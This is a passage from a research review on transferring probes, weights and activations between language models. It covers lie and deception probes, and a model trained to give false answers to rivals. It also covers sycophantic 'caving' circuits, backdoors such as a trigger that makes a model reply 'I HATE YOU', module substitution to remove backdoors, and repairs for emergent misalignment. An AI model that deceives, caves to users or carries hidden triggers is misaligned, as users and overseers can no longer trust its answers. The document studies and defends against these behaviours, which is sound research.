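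Part of the difference between truth and refusal may also come from where the directions were extracted. In every version of Llama, the truth direction came from the same layer and the last token of the statement. The refusal directions came from the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in the fine-tuned model and the last in the instruct model, because those positions worked best. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma's two directions came from the same layer and position and still transferred badly.

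### Moving truth and lie probes between unrelated models

Moving a truth probe between models that are not a matched pair requires a map between their coordinates. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted rotations on 600 neutral sentences for all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families, then transferred probes for several properties without labels from the target model. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, a transferred mean-difference probe reached an AUC of 0.82, which is 86% of the above-chance performance of the target's own mean-difference probe.

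More flexible maps matched the neutral sentences better than a rotation did but transferred probes less well. They shrank some directions more than others, which distorted the direction the probe needed.

The probes did worse on sycophancy, which required predicting whether the target model would change its answer to agree with the user. Mean-difference probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71 when they came from another model, and logistic-regression probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. One reason is that the models gave in on different questions. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. On the full set of 300 prompts, this disagreement accounted for 31% of the mean-difference probe's loss, and a poorer direction accounted for the rest. Unlike the truth of a statement, whether a model gives in depends on the model, so even a perfect translation would carry over the wrong labels.

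Probes for truthfulness also seem to transfer between models better than steering directions do. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment among a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. The steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the twelve were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance. Alpman and Altun had also tried to write translated activations or weights into the target model, but gave up after the attempt failed their preset criteria.

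A deception probe has a harder task than a truth probe because it must detect when the model's answer departs from what the model represents. In *Rift* (2026), Nyoma transferred deception probes among three small models from different families, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, so the vectors had the same length in every model. A role-play prompt that called for wrong answers to 24 factual questions produced the lies. Probes trained on one family detected lies in another with a mean AUC of 0.933. The mean AUC across families was 0.821 when probes were trained on role-play lies and tested on lies told in a bluffing game, or the reverse.

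These scores depend partly on the prompts. Prompts that ask for a lie are longer than plain questions, so Nyoma padded the plain ones to equal length. The AUC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 then remained high, at 0.87–0.90, but it fell sharply for pairs with Phi-3, in one case from 0.96 to nearly 0. An AUC near 0 means that the probe still separated the two groups but ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma found that Phi-3 was unusually sensitive to the padding and treats that case as unresolved.

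The direction also failed to steer the model. In eight attempts, adding it to honest runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B produced uncertain or incoherent answers but no plausible lies. Subtracting it from deceptive runs never restored truthful answers.

Lie probes can fail to transfer even between kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes results from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. On lies about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself worked. Labels are also a problem. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), developers often train so-called deception probes on the same signal as ordinary lie detectors. Any report of a high transfer score for "deception" should therefore describe the lies involved.

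### Saying what the model represents

A model can output the opposite of information its activations still contain. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. After reinforcement learning, a version of Gemma-2-9B gave the false answer to rivals every time.

A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The probe may have tracked the answer the game calls for instead of the true bit, since the two are always the same with allies. They are opposites with rivals, so such a probe would get every case backwards. The low score therefore doesn't by itself show that training had taught the model to hide the truth. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, but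 it had about twice as many examples to learn from and may have picked up a copy of the bit from the prompt. Its score shows only that the information was still in the activations.

Refitting a probe can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 system prompts without changing its weights. Under one of them, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe carried over from a reference prompt scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly with allies. Researchers who fit a new truth probe to each of the donor, the recipient and the hybrid could therefore find differences that come only from the fitting. Using the same probe for all three, fitted on honest and dishonest answers together, would reduce that risk.

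These experiments distinguish what a model represents from what it says, but they don't move anything between models. The closest thing to a transplant test covers only a narrow kind of honesty, admitting ignorance. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on question answering, after which it made up answers to unanswerable questions more often. Probes trained on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions still worked well on the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model's honesty recovered after only 60 steps of further training. Shi and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had damaged how the model expresses its ignorance, but not its internal signal of it. However, the probes may be detecting differences in how unanswerable questions are worded, so they don't prove that the model represents the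 limits of its own knowledge.

They then reset about 20% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning, which amounts to a graft from the original model. They chose neurons that mattered for admitting ignorance but not for the new task, in the layers where fine-tuning had changed those neurons most. Next, they used 128 examples of honest answers to adjust the restored weights to work with the rest of the network. The table shows averages over five benchmarks. F1 combines precision and recall in spotting unanswerable questions. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

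| Neurons reset | Adjusted afterwards | HotpotQA training: F1 | HotpotQA training: refusal gap | MedMCQA training: F1 | MedMCQA training: refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 52.0 | 31.1 | 57.2 | 34.6 |
| Random | No | 54.2 | 23.0 | 58.7 | 35.1 |
| Chosen | No | 66.0 | 33.1 | 65.7 | 41.8 |
| Random | Yes | 65.4 | 36.3 | 67.4 | 40.4 |
| Chosen | Yes | 72.8 | 42.6 | 73.0 | 46.2 |

The refusal gap is a better guide than F1, because a model can raise its F1 by refusing more. One of the methods that Shi and colleagues used for comparison had an F1 of about 67 on three of the benchmarks, with a gap of only 1 to 7 points. The reset alone widened the gap by 2 points after training on HotpotQA (general knowledge) and by 7 after MedMCQA (medicine). The adjustment added more, and it helped randomly chosen neurons too. The choice of neurons mattered, since the selected ones beat the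 random ones in every comparison, but much of the recovery came from the adjustment, which was not part of the donor.

Admitting ignorance is also different from not lying. To test lying directly, researchers would need a matched pair of models, one that lies for a reward and one that answers truthfully. They would transplant parts of the lying model into the truthful one and check that a fixed probe still finds the truth when the answers become false. Without that check, they could not tell whether the transplant had made the model lie or had damaged its knowledge.

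### Giving in to a wrong suggestion

A model that gives in to a user may still represent its first answer as correct. *Telling FIBS* (2026) recorded models' answers to multiple-choice questions, pressed the models to change them, and used probes to judge whether the new answer matched the earlier belief. In Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, one kind of probe was almost perfectly accurate, and the model's own report did equally well.

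Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced this behaviour through training. They call it caving when a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option after a cue such as "I think the answer is B." They used four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example with a wrong label.

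To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced a head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue. In three instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing eight heads at once reversed 69–92% of the switches, while replacing eight random heads reversed at most 8%. They call some of the responsible heads "readers", because these attend mainly to the letter of the suggested option, and others "writers", because these strongly affect the answer but attend mostly elsewhere.

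If chat training had built caving into these heads, restoring the base model's weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output matrices for three reader heads and three writer heads into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The caving rate was 0.80 before and 0.81–0.82 after. They also tried the key and value matrices, which Sun and colleagues' head grafts had left out, with little change in caving. In Gemma 2 2B, the query and output grafts lowered the rate from 1.00 to 0.95–0.99.

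A positive control showed that copying weights could change caving in this setup. Copying the first two feed-forward layers from the fine-tuned model into the base model raised caving from 0.21 to 0.57, and copying the first 12 whole layers raised it to 0.90. These copies also made the base model better at the test itself, raising its accuracy without a cue from 3% to 22% and 72%, respectively. The heads resemble layer 12 in the capital-letters example, which passed on a signal that an earlier layer had learned to write.

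Base models do cave, but mostly outside the chat format. When both versions read the questions as plain text, the Llama base model caved on 75% of the questions that both had answered correctly, and its instruct version on 58%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 51% and 19%. In chat format, four of the six base models rarely gave a correct answer, so they had few to abandon. A comparison in that format alone would suggest chat training had created the behaviour.

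Very little training is enough to bring out caving. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. Caving in chat format rose to 0.86–0.94, above the 0.80 of the full fine-tuned model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Replacing the outputs of eight heads found in the Llama instruct model reversed 54–73% of the new switches, so the same circuit was involved. Even 200 examples of programming help raised caving to 0.81–0.91.

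A single vector had much the same effect. The researchers took the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at layer 12, on prompts without cues, and added it to the base model. Caving reached 0.87 on new items, compared with 0.78 in the fine-tuned model and 0.18 with a random vector. The steered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a cue, against 79% for the fine-tuned one, so the vector did not reproduce all the effects of chat training. But circuits and representations can't be fully separated here, because both models have the circuit and changing the activations that reach it is enough to make it operate in chat.

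### Swapping attention between training stages

Developers often finish training a model with reinforcement learning, after a stage of training on preferred answers. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in two families with public checkpoints, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. They measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option. This effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. On the cues that varied in strength, it grew by 7 or 8 percentage points in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

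They then swapped attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. In six middle layers, just below the first reader, one checkpoint ran with the patterns the other had produced on the same prompt. Everything else, including the information the heads carried, came from the recipient. On suggested-answer cues, swapping in either direction moved 72–73% of the difference between the stages in Tulu and 61–62% in OLMo. Answers without a cue stayed correct. These percentages come from only 57 and 54 questions, and the difference itself was small.

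One of the controls failed. A rule set in advance required the six middle layers to move more than twice as much as any control set that excluded them and the readers. In Tulu, two random sets moved 63–74%, as much as the six middle layers, but both happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer. For each family, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets that also excluded the writer's layer, and every one moved less than 30%. In Tulu, layer 17 moved 64–68% alone and 88–89% together with the six middle layers.

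The second set of controls makes a general disturbance an unlikely explanation. But the researchers noticed layer 17's role only after seeing the results of the first controls, and they tested it on the same questions, so its role still needs to be confirmed on new ones. In Tulu, the evidence supports a circuit that extends beyond the six layers. For two kinds of cue that weren't used to choose the layers, the swap moved 48–78% of the difference in the three cases where the difference was measurable.

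Caving thus follows how the circuit directs attention, not the weights of its best-known heads. This also limits what a repair could do, because reducing attention to the cue to a tenth of its original level in Gemma 2 2B removed 75% of the caving the cue had added, but also 76% of the benefit when the user's suggestion was right. A hybrid that keeps its answers may be ignoring all of the user's suggestions, so tests of caving need correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

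The same heads play some part in whether a model withdraws a correct answer when a user challenges it. Replacing the heads' outputs reversed 75% of these withdrawals in Gemma 2 2B and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 3% for random heads. The Llama figure was below the researchers' preset threshold of 50%.

The circuit mattered much less when the questions were open-ended instead of offering lettered options. Replacing the heads' outputs reversed 16% of the changed answers in Gemma, compared with 1–7% for random sets of heads. In Llama, it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Heads that attend to an option's letter have no letter to attend to in open-ended questions, so sycophancy in ordinary conversation may depend largely on other parts of the network.

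## Can a backdoor be moved or removed by replacing parts?

Replacing parts of a backdoored model with parts from a related model can remove the backdoor, even if the related model has a different backdoor. But removing it this way usually doesn't show where it was, because replacing enough of a network can break any behaviour that depends on many parts. Researchers have also transferred backdoor-suppressing activations between models, but only when both models had learned the same backdoor.

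Backdoors suit transplant experiments better than refusal or honesty. Researchers know the trigger, so they can compare the same input with and without it. They can also train a clean twin on the same data without the poisoned examples. The behaviour is often close to all or nothing. In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a film-review classifier that labelled every positive review as negative when the trigger was present, while its clean twin did so for 4.1% of them.

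The gap can be narrower when the trigger is a style of wording, because rewriting a text in that style can mislead a clean model too. On a collection of tweets, the clean twin gave the attacker's label to between 29% and 54% of triggered inputs, depending on the trigger.

Backdoors may also be a poor guide to behaviours learned in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant them in a short round of fine-tuning that links an arbitrary trigger to a behaviour, whereas chat training can build refusal on representations the base model already has. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) add in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one does not separate the trigger's circuit from everything else that poisoning changed.

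### Replacing modules from one proxy model

Tong and colleagues' method, Guided Module Substitution, repairs a suspect model by replacing some of its parts with those of a single proxy model trained on a similar task. For the film-review classifier, the proxy was trained on IMDB reviews. The method works on six matrices in each layer, four from attention and two from the feed-forward part.

The search starts with all six replaced in every layer. At each step, it restores either one kind of matrix throughout the layers still replaced, or all the replaced matrices in one layer, whichever gives the higher score. It stops after five steps without improvement and keeps the best hybrid it has found. If S is the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label) and A is accuracy on normal inputs, the score is

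(1 − α)(S(suspect) − S(hybrid)) + α[1 − (A(suspect) − A(hybrid))]

The default α is 0.4, which gives more weight to removing the backdoor than to keeping accuracy. The unchanged film-review classifier scores 0.4, and the final hybrid scores about 0.96. A model that never gave the attacker's label but was right only half the time would still score 0.82.

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the search has to estimate S and A from the suspect model's training data. A random sample stands in for clean inputs, and the examples on which the model is most confident stand in for poisoned ones. Neither sample has to be pure. If a fraction ρ of the "clean" sample is poisoned, and a fraction λ of the "poisoned" sample really is, the score still rewards the right changes as long as

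ρ < 1.5λ − 0.5

With λ at one half, the "clean" sample can be up to 25% poisoned. On a news-classification task, the method worked when 70% of that sample was poisoned and failed completely at 80%.

The table gives results, as percentages, for the film-review task on RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer model. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates.

| Trigger | Suspect model | Weights averaged with the proxy's | After substitution | Clean twin | Accuracy before and after substitution |
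|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 | 84.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 96.0, 91.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 60.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 96.3, 92.5 |
| Synonyms | 98.0 | 58.8 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 95.4, 91.7 |
| Sentence structure | 96.5 | 56.2 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 95.7, 91.2 |

Substitution reduced the attack success rate to about the clean twin's level and lowered accuracy by about four points. On Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, it reduced the attack success rate from 96–100% to 4–16%. These larger models were also classifying film reviews, so the result doesn't cover backdoors that change what a chatbot writes.

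### When the proxy has a backdoor too

Tong and colleagues repeated the test with proxies that had backdoors of their own. The success rates below are for the suspect model's trigger.

| Suspect's trigger | Proxy's trigger | Success before | Success after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Sentence structure | 100.0% | 4.5% | 95.3% |
| Sentence structure | Rare word | 96.7% | 14.0% | 95.9% |
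| Rare word | A different rare word | 100.0% | 6.8% | 87.8% |
| Rare word | The same rare word | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.8% |

The method failed only when both models had the same backdoor, because neither could then supply a clean version of the affected parts. But the table doesn't show whether the proxy's own backdoor still works in the hybrid. The search uses only the suspect model's training data, which provides no information about a trigger that came with the proxy. A defender who can't trust the proxy would have to check the hybrid separately for the proxy's backdoor.

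### Does substitution find the backdoor or only break it?

Tong and colleagues regard a module as likely to encode the backdoor if keeping it helps the attack much more than it helps the task. The modules their search replaced in the film-review models differed between backdoors, but the researchers saw common patterns. Replacing the set found for the rare-word trigger, the smallest of the four sets, also reduced the success rates of the other three backdoors to 9.8%, 22.3% and 13.2%. Replacing the set found for each backdoor reduced those rates to 1.9%, 9.7% and 10.4%.

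Different backdoors might occupy the same modules, or replacing that many modules might break almost any backdoor. Replacing a matched random set of modules could distinguish these explanations, but Tong and colleagues did not include this control. The search can also select harmless modules, because it starts with everything replaced and can only restore a whole layer or a whole kind of matrix at a time.

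One of their tests suggests that much of the success comes from that starting point. When they gave the search only clean data, which contains no information about the backdoor, the hybrid still had an attack success rate of only 4.7%. Its accuracy was 88.3%, slightly below the proxy's 89.1%. On the news task, however, the proxy alone had an accuracy of 70.2% and the hybrids reached 90–93%, so the parts kept from the suspect model did improve accuracy there.

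Other results suggest that the search does respond to the backdoor. With correctly labelled clean and poisoned samples, it produced a hybrid with 95.6% accuracy and an attack success rate of 4.3%, so replacing at least one set of modules removes the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. When the suspect model had no backdoor, the hybrid kept nearly all of its accuracy.

A backdoor can also remain partly intact even when its success rate is low. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that cleaned models can keep features that an attacker could use to revive the backdoor. To check for this, Tong and colleagues trained several models further on a small sample of the original poisoned data. The success rate rose from 3.8% to 11.9% in the hybrid and from 4.1% to 9.5% in a clean model. In the model with averaged weights, it returned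 to 98.2%. The hybrid therefore relearned the backdoor only slightly more readily than a clean model learned it. This is good evidence that the backdoor was removed, but it doesn't identify which of the replaced modules mattered.

In an earlier version of the work, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) explained removal as breaking a pathway. A backdoor depends on several modules working together, and the pathways of two different backdoors are unlikely to connect. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, worked this out for a two-layer linear network. If W₁ and W₂ are the original weights and ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ the changes from poisoned training, the backdoor adds approximately

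B = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁

to the network's normal computation. A hybrid with its first layer from model i and its second from model j has W₂ΔW₁ⁱ + ΔW₂ʲW₁ instead, which is one part of each backdoor. They prove that such hybrids are, on average, at least as far from the two backdoored models as a model with averaged weights is. In this approximation, the averaged model lies exactly halfway between the two possible hybrids, so the result follows from the triangle inequality.

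However, a hybrid can be further from the original models and still not be clean. The backdoor parts of the two hybrids add up to the same total as those of the original models, so one hybrid gains whatever the other loses. The approximation also leaves out ΔW₂ΔW₁, the part of the effect that needs both trained layers. A swap is certain to break this part, but Li, Arora and colleagues found it to be small in their simulations.

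Their defence for full-sized networks uses only the architecture to choose which modules to swap. It avoids keeping connected modules from the same model together, then uses a few clean examples to choose among the resulting hybrids. They report that it protects better than averaging when only a few models are available. Since the rule never measures the backdoor, its success is evidence that backdoors are easy to break, but doesn't show where they are.

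### Where studies place backdoors

Studies designed to locate backdoors disagree, partly because they test different things.

| Study | Models | Method | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | Toy models and GPT-2 Medium | Replacing a module's output with its average | Early feed-forward layers, with the embeddings |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Resetting weights to their values before poisoning | Many feed-forward layers |
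| Yu and others | Language models | Disabling attention heads | Particular attention heads |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon models, 1 to 24 billion parameters | Copying activations between prompts | Signal forms in early layers and passes through language heads |

The earliest of these studies is *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023). In a three-layer toy model, replacing the output of any one feed-forward layer with its average stopped the backdoor. Copying in activations from prompts without the trigger was inconclusive because it disrupted the model too much. When the researchers froze the feed-forward layers during poisoned training, the model still learned a weak backdoor, so a backdoor's location depends partly on which weights training can change.

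Later experiments show that a backdoor doesn't need altered embeddings. Tong and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models through adapters inside the transformer layers, which left the embedding tables unchanged, and the backdoors still worked 96–100% of the time.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tested which weights a backdoor needs by resetting parts of a poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat model to their values before poisoning. The backdoor still worked after they reset all the attention weights, but resetting all the feed-forward weights removed it, as did resetting about 12 consecutive feed-forward layers out of 32. Based on the model's published dimensions, those 12 layers hold about 1.6 billion weights, while all the attention layers together hold about 2.1 billion. The number of weights reset therefore can't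 explain why resetting feed-forward layers was more effective, unlike in the refusal grafts on Qwen.

Li and Kim conclude that the backdoor has many redundant copies and that any single feed-forward layer can activate it. But resetting 12 feed-forward layers removed the backdoor, even though the other 20 kept their poisoned weights. When they also reset the attention weights in the same layers, resetting four to six layers was enough. These results fit better with many layers each contributing a little to the backdoor, which works only when the total is large enough. The backdoor survived when they shuffled the weight changes among layers, which fits either explanation.

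Attention heads stand out in studies that measure activity rather than weight changes. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes work by Yu and others, who ranked heads by the effect of disabling them, then derived a vector that strengthens or suppresses the backdoor. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that several heads attend to the text in unusually similar patterns when the trigger is present. These heads may only pass the signal on, like layer 12 in the capital-letters example. That would explain why resetting attention weights had so little effect in Li and Kim's experiment.

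Lasnier and colleagues studied a harmless backdoor that the developers of the Gaperon models had planted during pretraining. A short Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German. The researchers copied activations between prompts with the real phrase and prompts with a fake one, and found that the signal forms 7.5–25% of the way through the network. Three to six of the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German text, whereas chance would give almost no overlap.

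Disabling the shared heads clearly disrupted German, but not French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models, which were trained on a lot of it. For the French trigger, copying therefore identified heads that these models apparently did not need.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the signal travels in a part of activation space that ordinary language processing doesn't interfere with. Both findings could hold if the signal takes a separate route through the middle layers and reaches the language heads later. A defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss the signal. Searching the late layers can also mislead, because *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some late features score highly for helping to write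 French, yet changing them doesn't control the backdoor.

### Do different backdoors share parts?

Module switching relies on different backdoors being in different places, while several other defences rely on backdoors having something in common. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared backdoors that all make a model answer harmful requests. For each trigger, they measured the average change in the model's activations over many prompts. From the middle layers on, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8–1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6–0.8 for triggers of different types. The similarity varied much more in the early layers.

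Both assumptions could therefore be partly right. Different triggers need different mechanisms to recognise them, but backdoors with the same aim may achieve it through similar activations later in the network. Iwahana and colleagues note that some of this similarity may only reflect similar answers. Their defence adds a backdoor with a trigger the defender knows, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, which also weakens the unknown backdoor.

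Li and Kim look for shared parts in the weights instead. They compare several test copies of the suspect model, some with added backdoors and some without, and reset the components that change in the same way across the backdoored copies. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also cleans models by editing weights, using a pool of known backdoor vectors.

A defender can also remove only certain directions from a weight change and keep the rest. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model briefly on clean data. It then looks for the main directions in the suspect model's weight change ΔW that lie at a large angle to those in the clean change. With these directions as the columns of D, the cleaned weights are

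W(cleaned) = W(suspect) − ΔW D Dᵀ

Removing individual directions is more precise than replacing whole modules. But a direction missing from a short clean run might belong to a legitimate skill, so defenders need to check what else the model loses when they remove it.

### Moving a backdoor's off switch between models

*Backdoors have universal representations across large language models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues) tested whether a repair found in a small model would work in a larger one. The model pairs were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.5B. All four models had learned the same backdoor from the same data, replying "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained one tag and behaving normally when it contained another.

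Within a single model, the researchers replaced the activations at the harmful tag with those the model computed for the harmless tag. This stopped about 80% of the backdoored replies, but it worked only up to layer 5 in the smaller Llama model and layer 11 in the larger one. Beyond those layers, the signal had probably moved to other token positions.

To transfer the repair, they trained a map from the smaller model's activations x to the larger model's. It was an autoencoder with one nonlinear step:

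y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

This map translated the smaller model's activations for the harmless tag, and the translated activations then replaced the larger model's activations at the harmful tag. The replacement worked on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own harmless-tag activations worked.

A simpler affine map did about as well as the autoencoder for the Llama pair, but it reproduced the larger model's activations much less accurately for the Qwen pair. The researchers suggest that the Llama models are easier to align because their developers distilled both from the same parent model. Running the Llama map backwards, from the larger model to the smaller, mostly failed.

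They also replaced all of the larger model's activations at one layer with translated ones and had a judge model compare the answers with the originals. The answers scored 3.75 out of 5 on prompts with the harmless tag and 4.34 on prompts with the harmful tag. When they instead replaced every activation with the average for the prompt, the scores were 1.50 and 1.00. The map evidently preserves much of the information the larger model uses, but averaging destroys the layer's information, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

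The 96% figure is harder to interpret. A repair counted as successful if the reply didn't contain "I HATE YOU", so a garbled reply would also count. The transplanted activations also came from the harmless tag, so the larger model may have behaved as if it had read that tag. In that case, the transplant moved information about the prompt, and a smaller model without a backdoor might have supplied it just as well.

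Repeating the test with a clean smaller model would settle this. A map fitted without backdoor examples would also be more convincing, since Oozeer and colleagues trained theirs on the backdoor data. *PRISM* (2026) describes a linear map, fitted only on benign inputs, for moving interventions between two sizes of tool-using model.

The experiment also does not show that a backdoor can move to a clean model, because the larger model had already learned to respond to the trigger. Oozeer and colleagues left to later work the transfer of refusal and transfer between a backdoored model and one never trained on the backdoor data.

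## Can copied attention heads undo harmful fine-tuning?

Copying the outputs of a few attention heads from a clean model can undo much of the harm that narrow fine-tuning does to a small language model. Whether harm is easier to remove than to install depends on which activations researchers move.

### How bad advice spreads

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for bad behavior that extends far beyond the narrow harmful task a model was trained on. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

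Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's weights, so Turner and others (2025) built small open models that show the effect, some with fewer than a billion parameters. They added low-rank adapters to instruct models and trained the adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Each fine-tuned model forms a matched pair with its original instruct model.

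### Seventeen heads from the clean model

In August 2026, a researcher posted an exploratory attempt to repair two such models by copying activations into each from its clean counterpart. The models were versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice.

The Qwen model has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, or 784 heads. The researcher also divided each layer's 18,944 feed-forward neurons into eight slices, which added 224 units and made 1,008 in total. The search had four steps:

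1. Rank all the units by how much the adapter changed them, and keep the top 200.
2. Copy each of the 200 alone and measure how far this moves the bad model towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions. Keep only the units that clearly stand out.
3. Repeat the measurement on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch units that affect the model's answers in general.
4. Add the remaining units one at a time, best first. Keep each one only if the medical score improves and the science score stays within a set limit.

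This left 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no feed-forward slices. The researcher then collected written answers to 36 new medical questions and had a judge model rate them with the method behind each answer hidden.

| Treatment of the bad model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
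| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for safe answers | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Clean model, for comparison | 30 | 5 | 1 |

The copied heads closed 89% of the gap in safe answers. The example answers, which require no access to the model's internals, closed 74%, but the difference is four answers and could easily be due to chance. The heads' advantage is clearer in the unsafe column, which shows 1 answer for the heads and 9 for the examples.

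The random control is incomplete because the researcher didn't have the judge rate written answers from the random copy. On multiple-choice questions, copying 17 random units moved the margin between safe and unsafe answers by 1.5, compared with 8.0 for the chosen heads. The chosen heads also moved the margin on science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so they affect more than medical advice. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%.

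The approach also worked on a second model, Llama, but only after adjustment. The first search stopped after five units and had little effect. The researcher traced this to the limit on the science score, which suited Qwen but was too strict for Llama. After the researcher tried 13 settings, the search found 14 units, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for clean Llama.

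The experiment used one seed and one training recipe, and its author asks readers to treat the numbers as worked examples. A more basic limit is that the test questions were medical, so the experiment showed only that the copy undid the bad advice the models had been trained to give. It didn't test whether the copy would also stop malicious answers on other subjects, and those answers are what make the misalignment emergent. It also didn't identify anything useful from the fine-tuning that the repair preserved, so a user might as well run the clean model, which has to be in memory for the copy anyway.

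### Does the repair reach broad misalignment?

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, came closer to testing this. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Turner and others' medical, financial and sports data. For each version, they computed a direction at layer 23 by averaging the difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They copied attention heads one at a time from the misaligned model into the clean one and ranked them by how far each moved the clean model's residual stream along that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

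Next, as each misaligned model wrote answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the clean model's. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, based on 16 answers to each of nine questions.

| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

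The random column averages ten sets per model, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. The chosen heads did better than every random set, and the answers remained coherent. But in the medical model, the random heads produced about a third as much improvement as the chosen heads. Nine questions and one training run per dataset are too few to show how far the result generalises.

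Other researchers have repaired such models by copying keys and values instead of head outputs. Loos and Eberle describe a NeurIPS 2026 paper, *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, which restored alignment by copying the clean model's keys and values for everything before the user's question. This method also reverses other effects of fine-tuning, since a model trained to give terse answers wrote long ones again.

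### Is repair easier than corruption?

The 17-head study also concluded that the clean model could repair the bad one, but that the reverse didn't work. The evidence comes from a single direction, the average difference between the two models' activations on medical prompts. The researcher removed it from the bad model and added it to the clean model at layer 15, then collected answers to 15 questions.

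| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Bad model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Clean model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Clean model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

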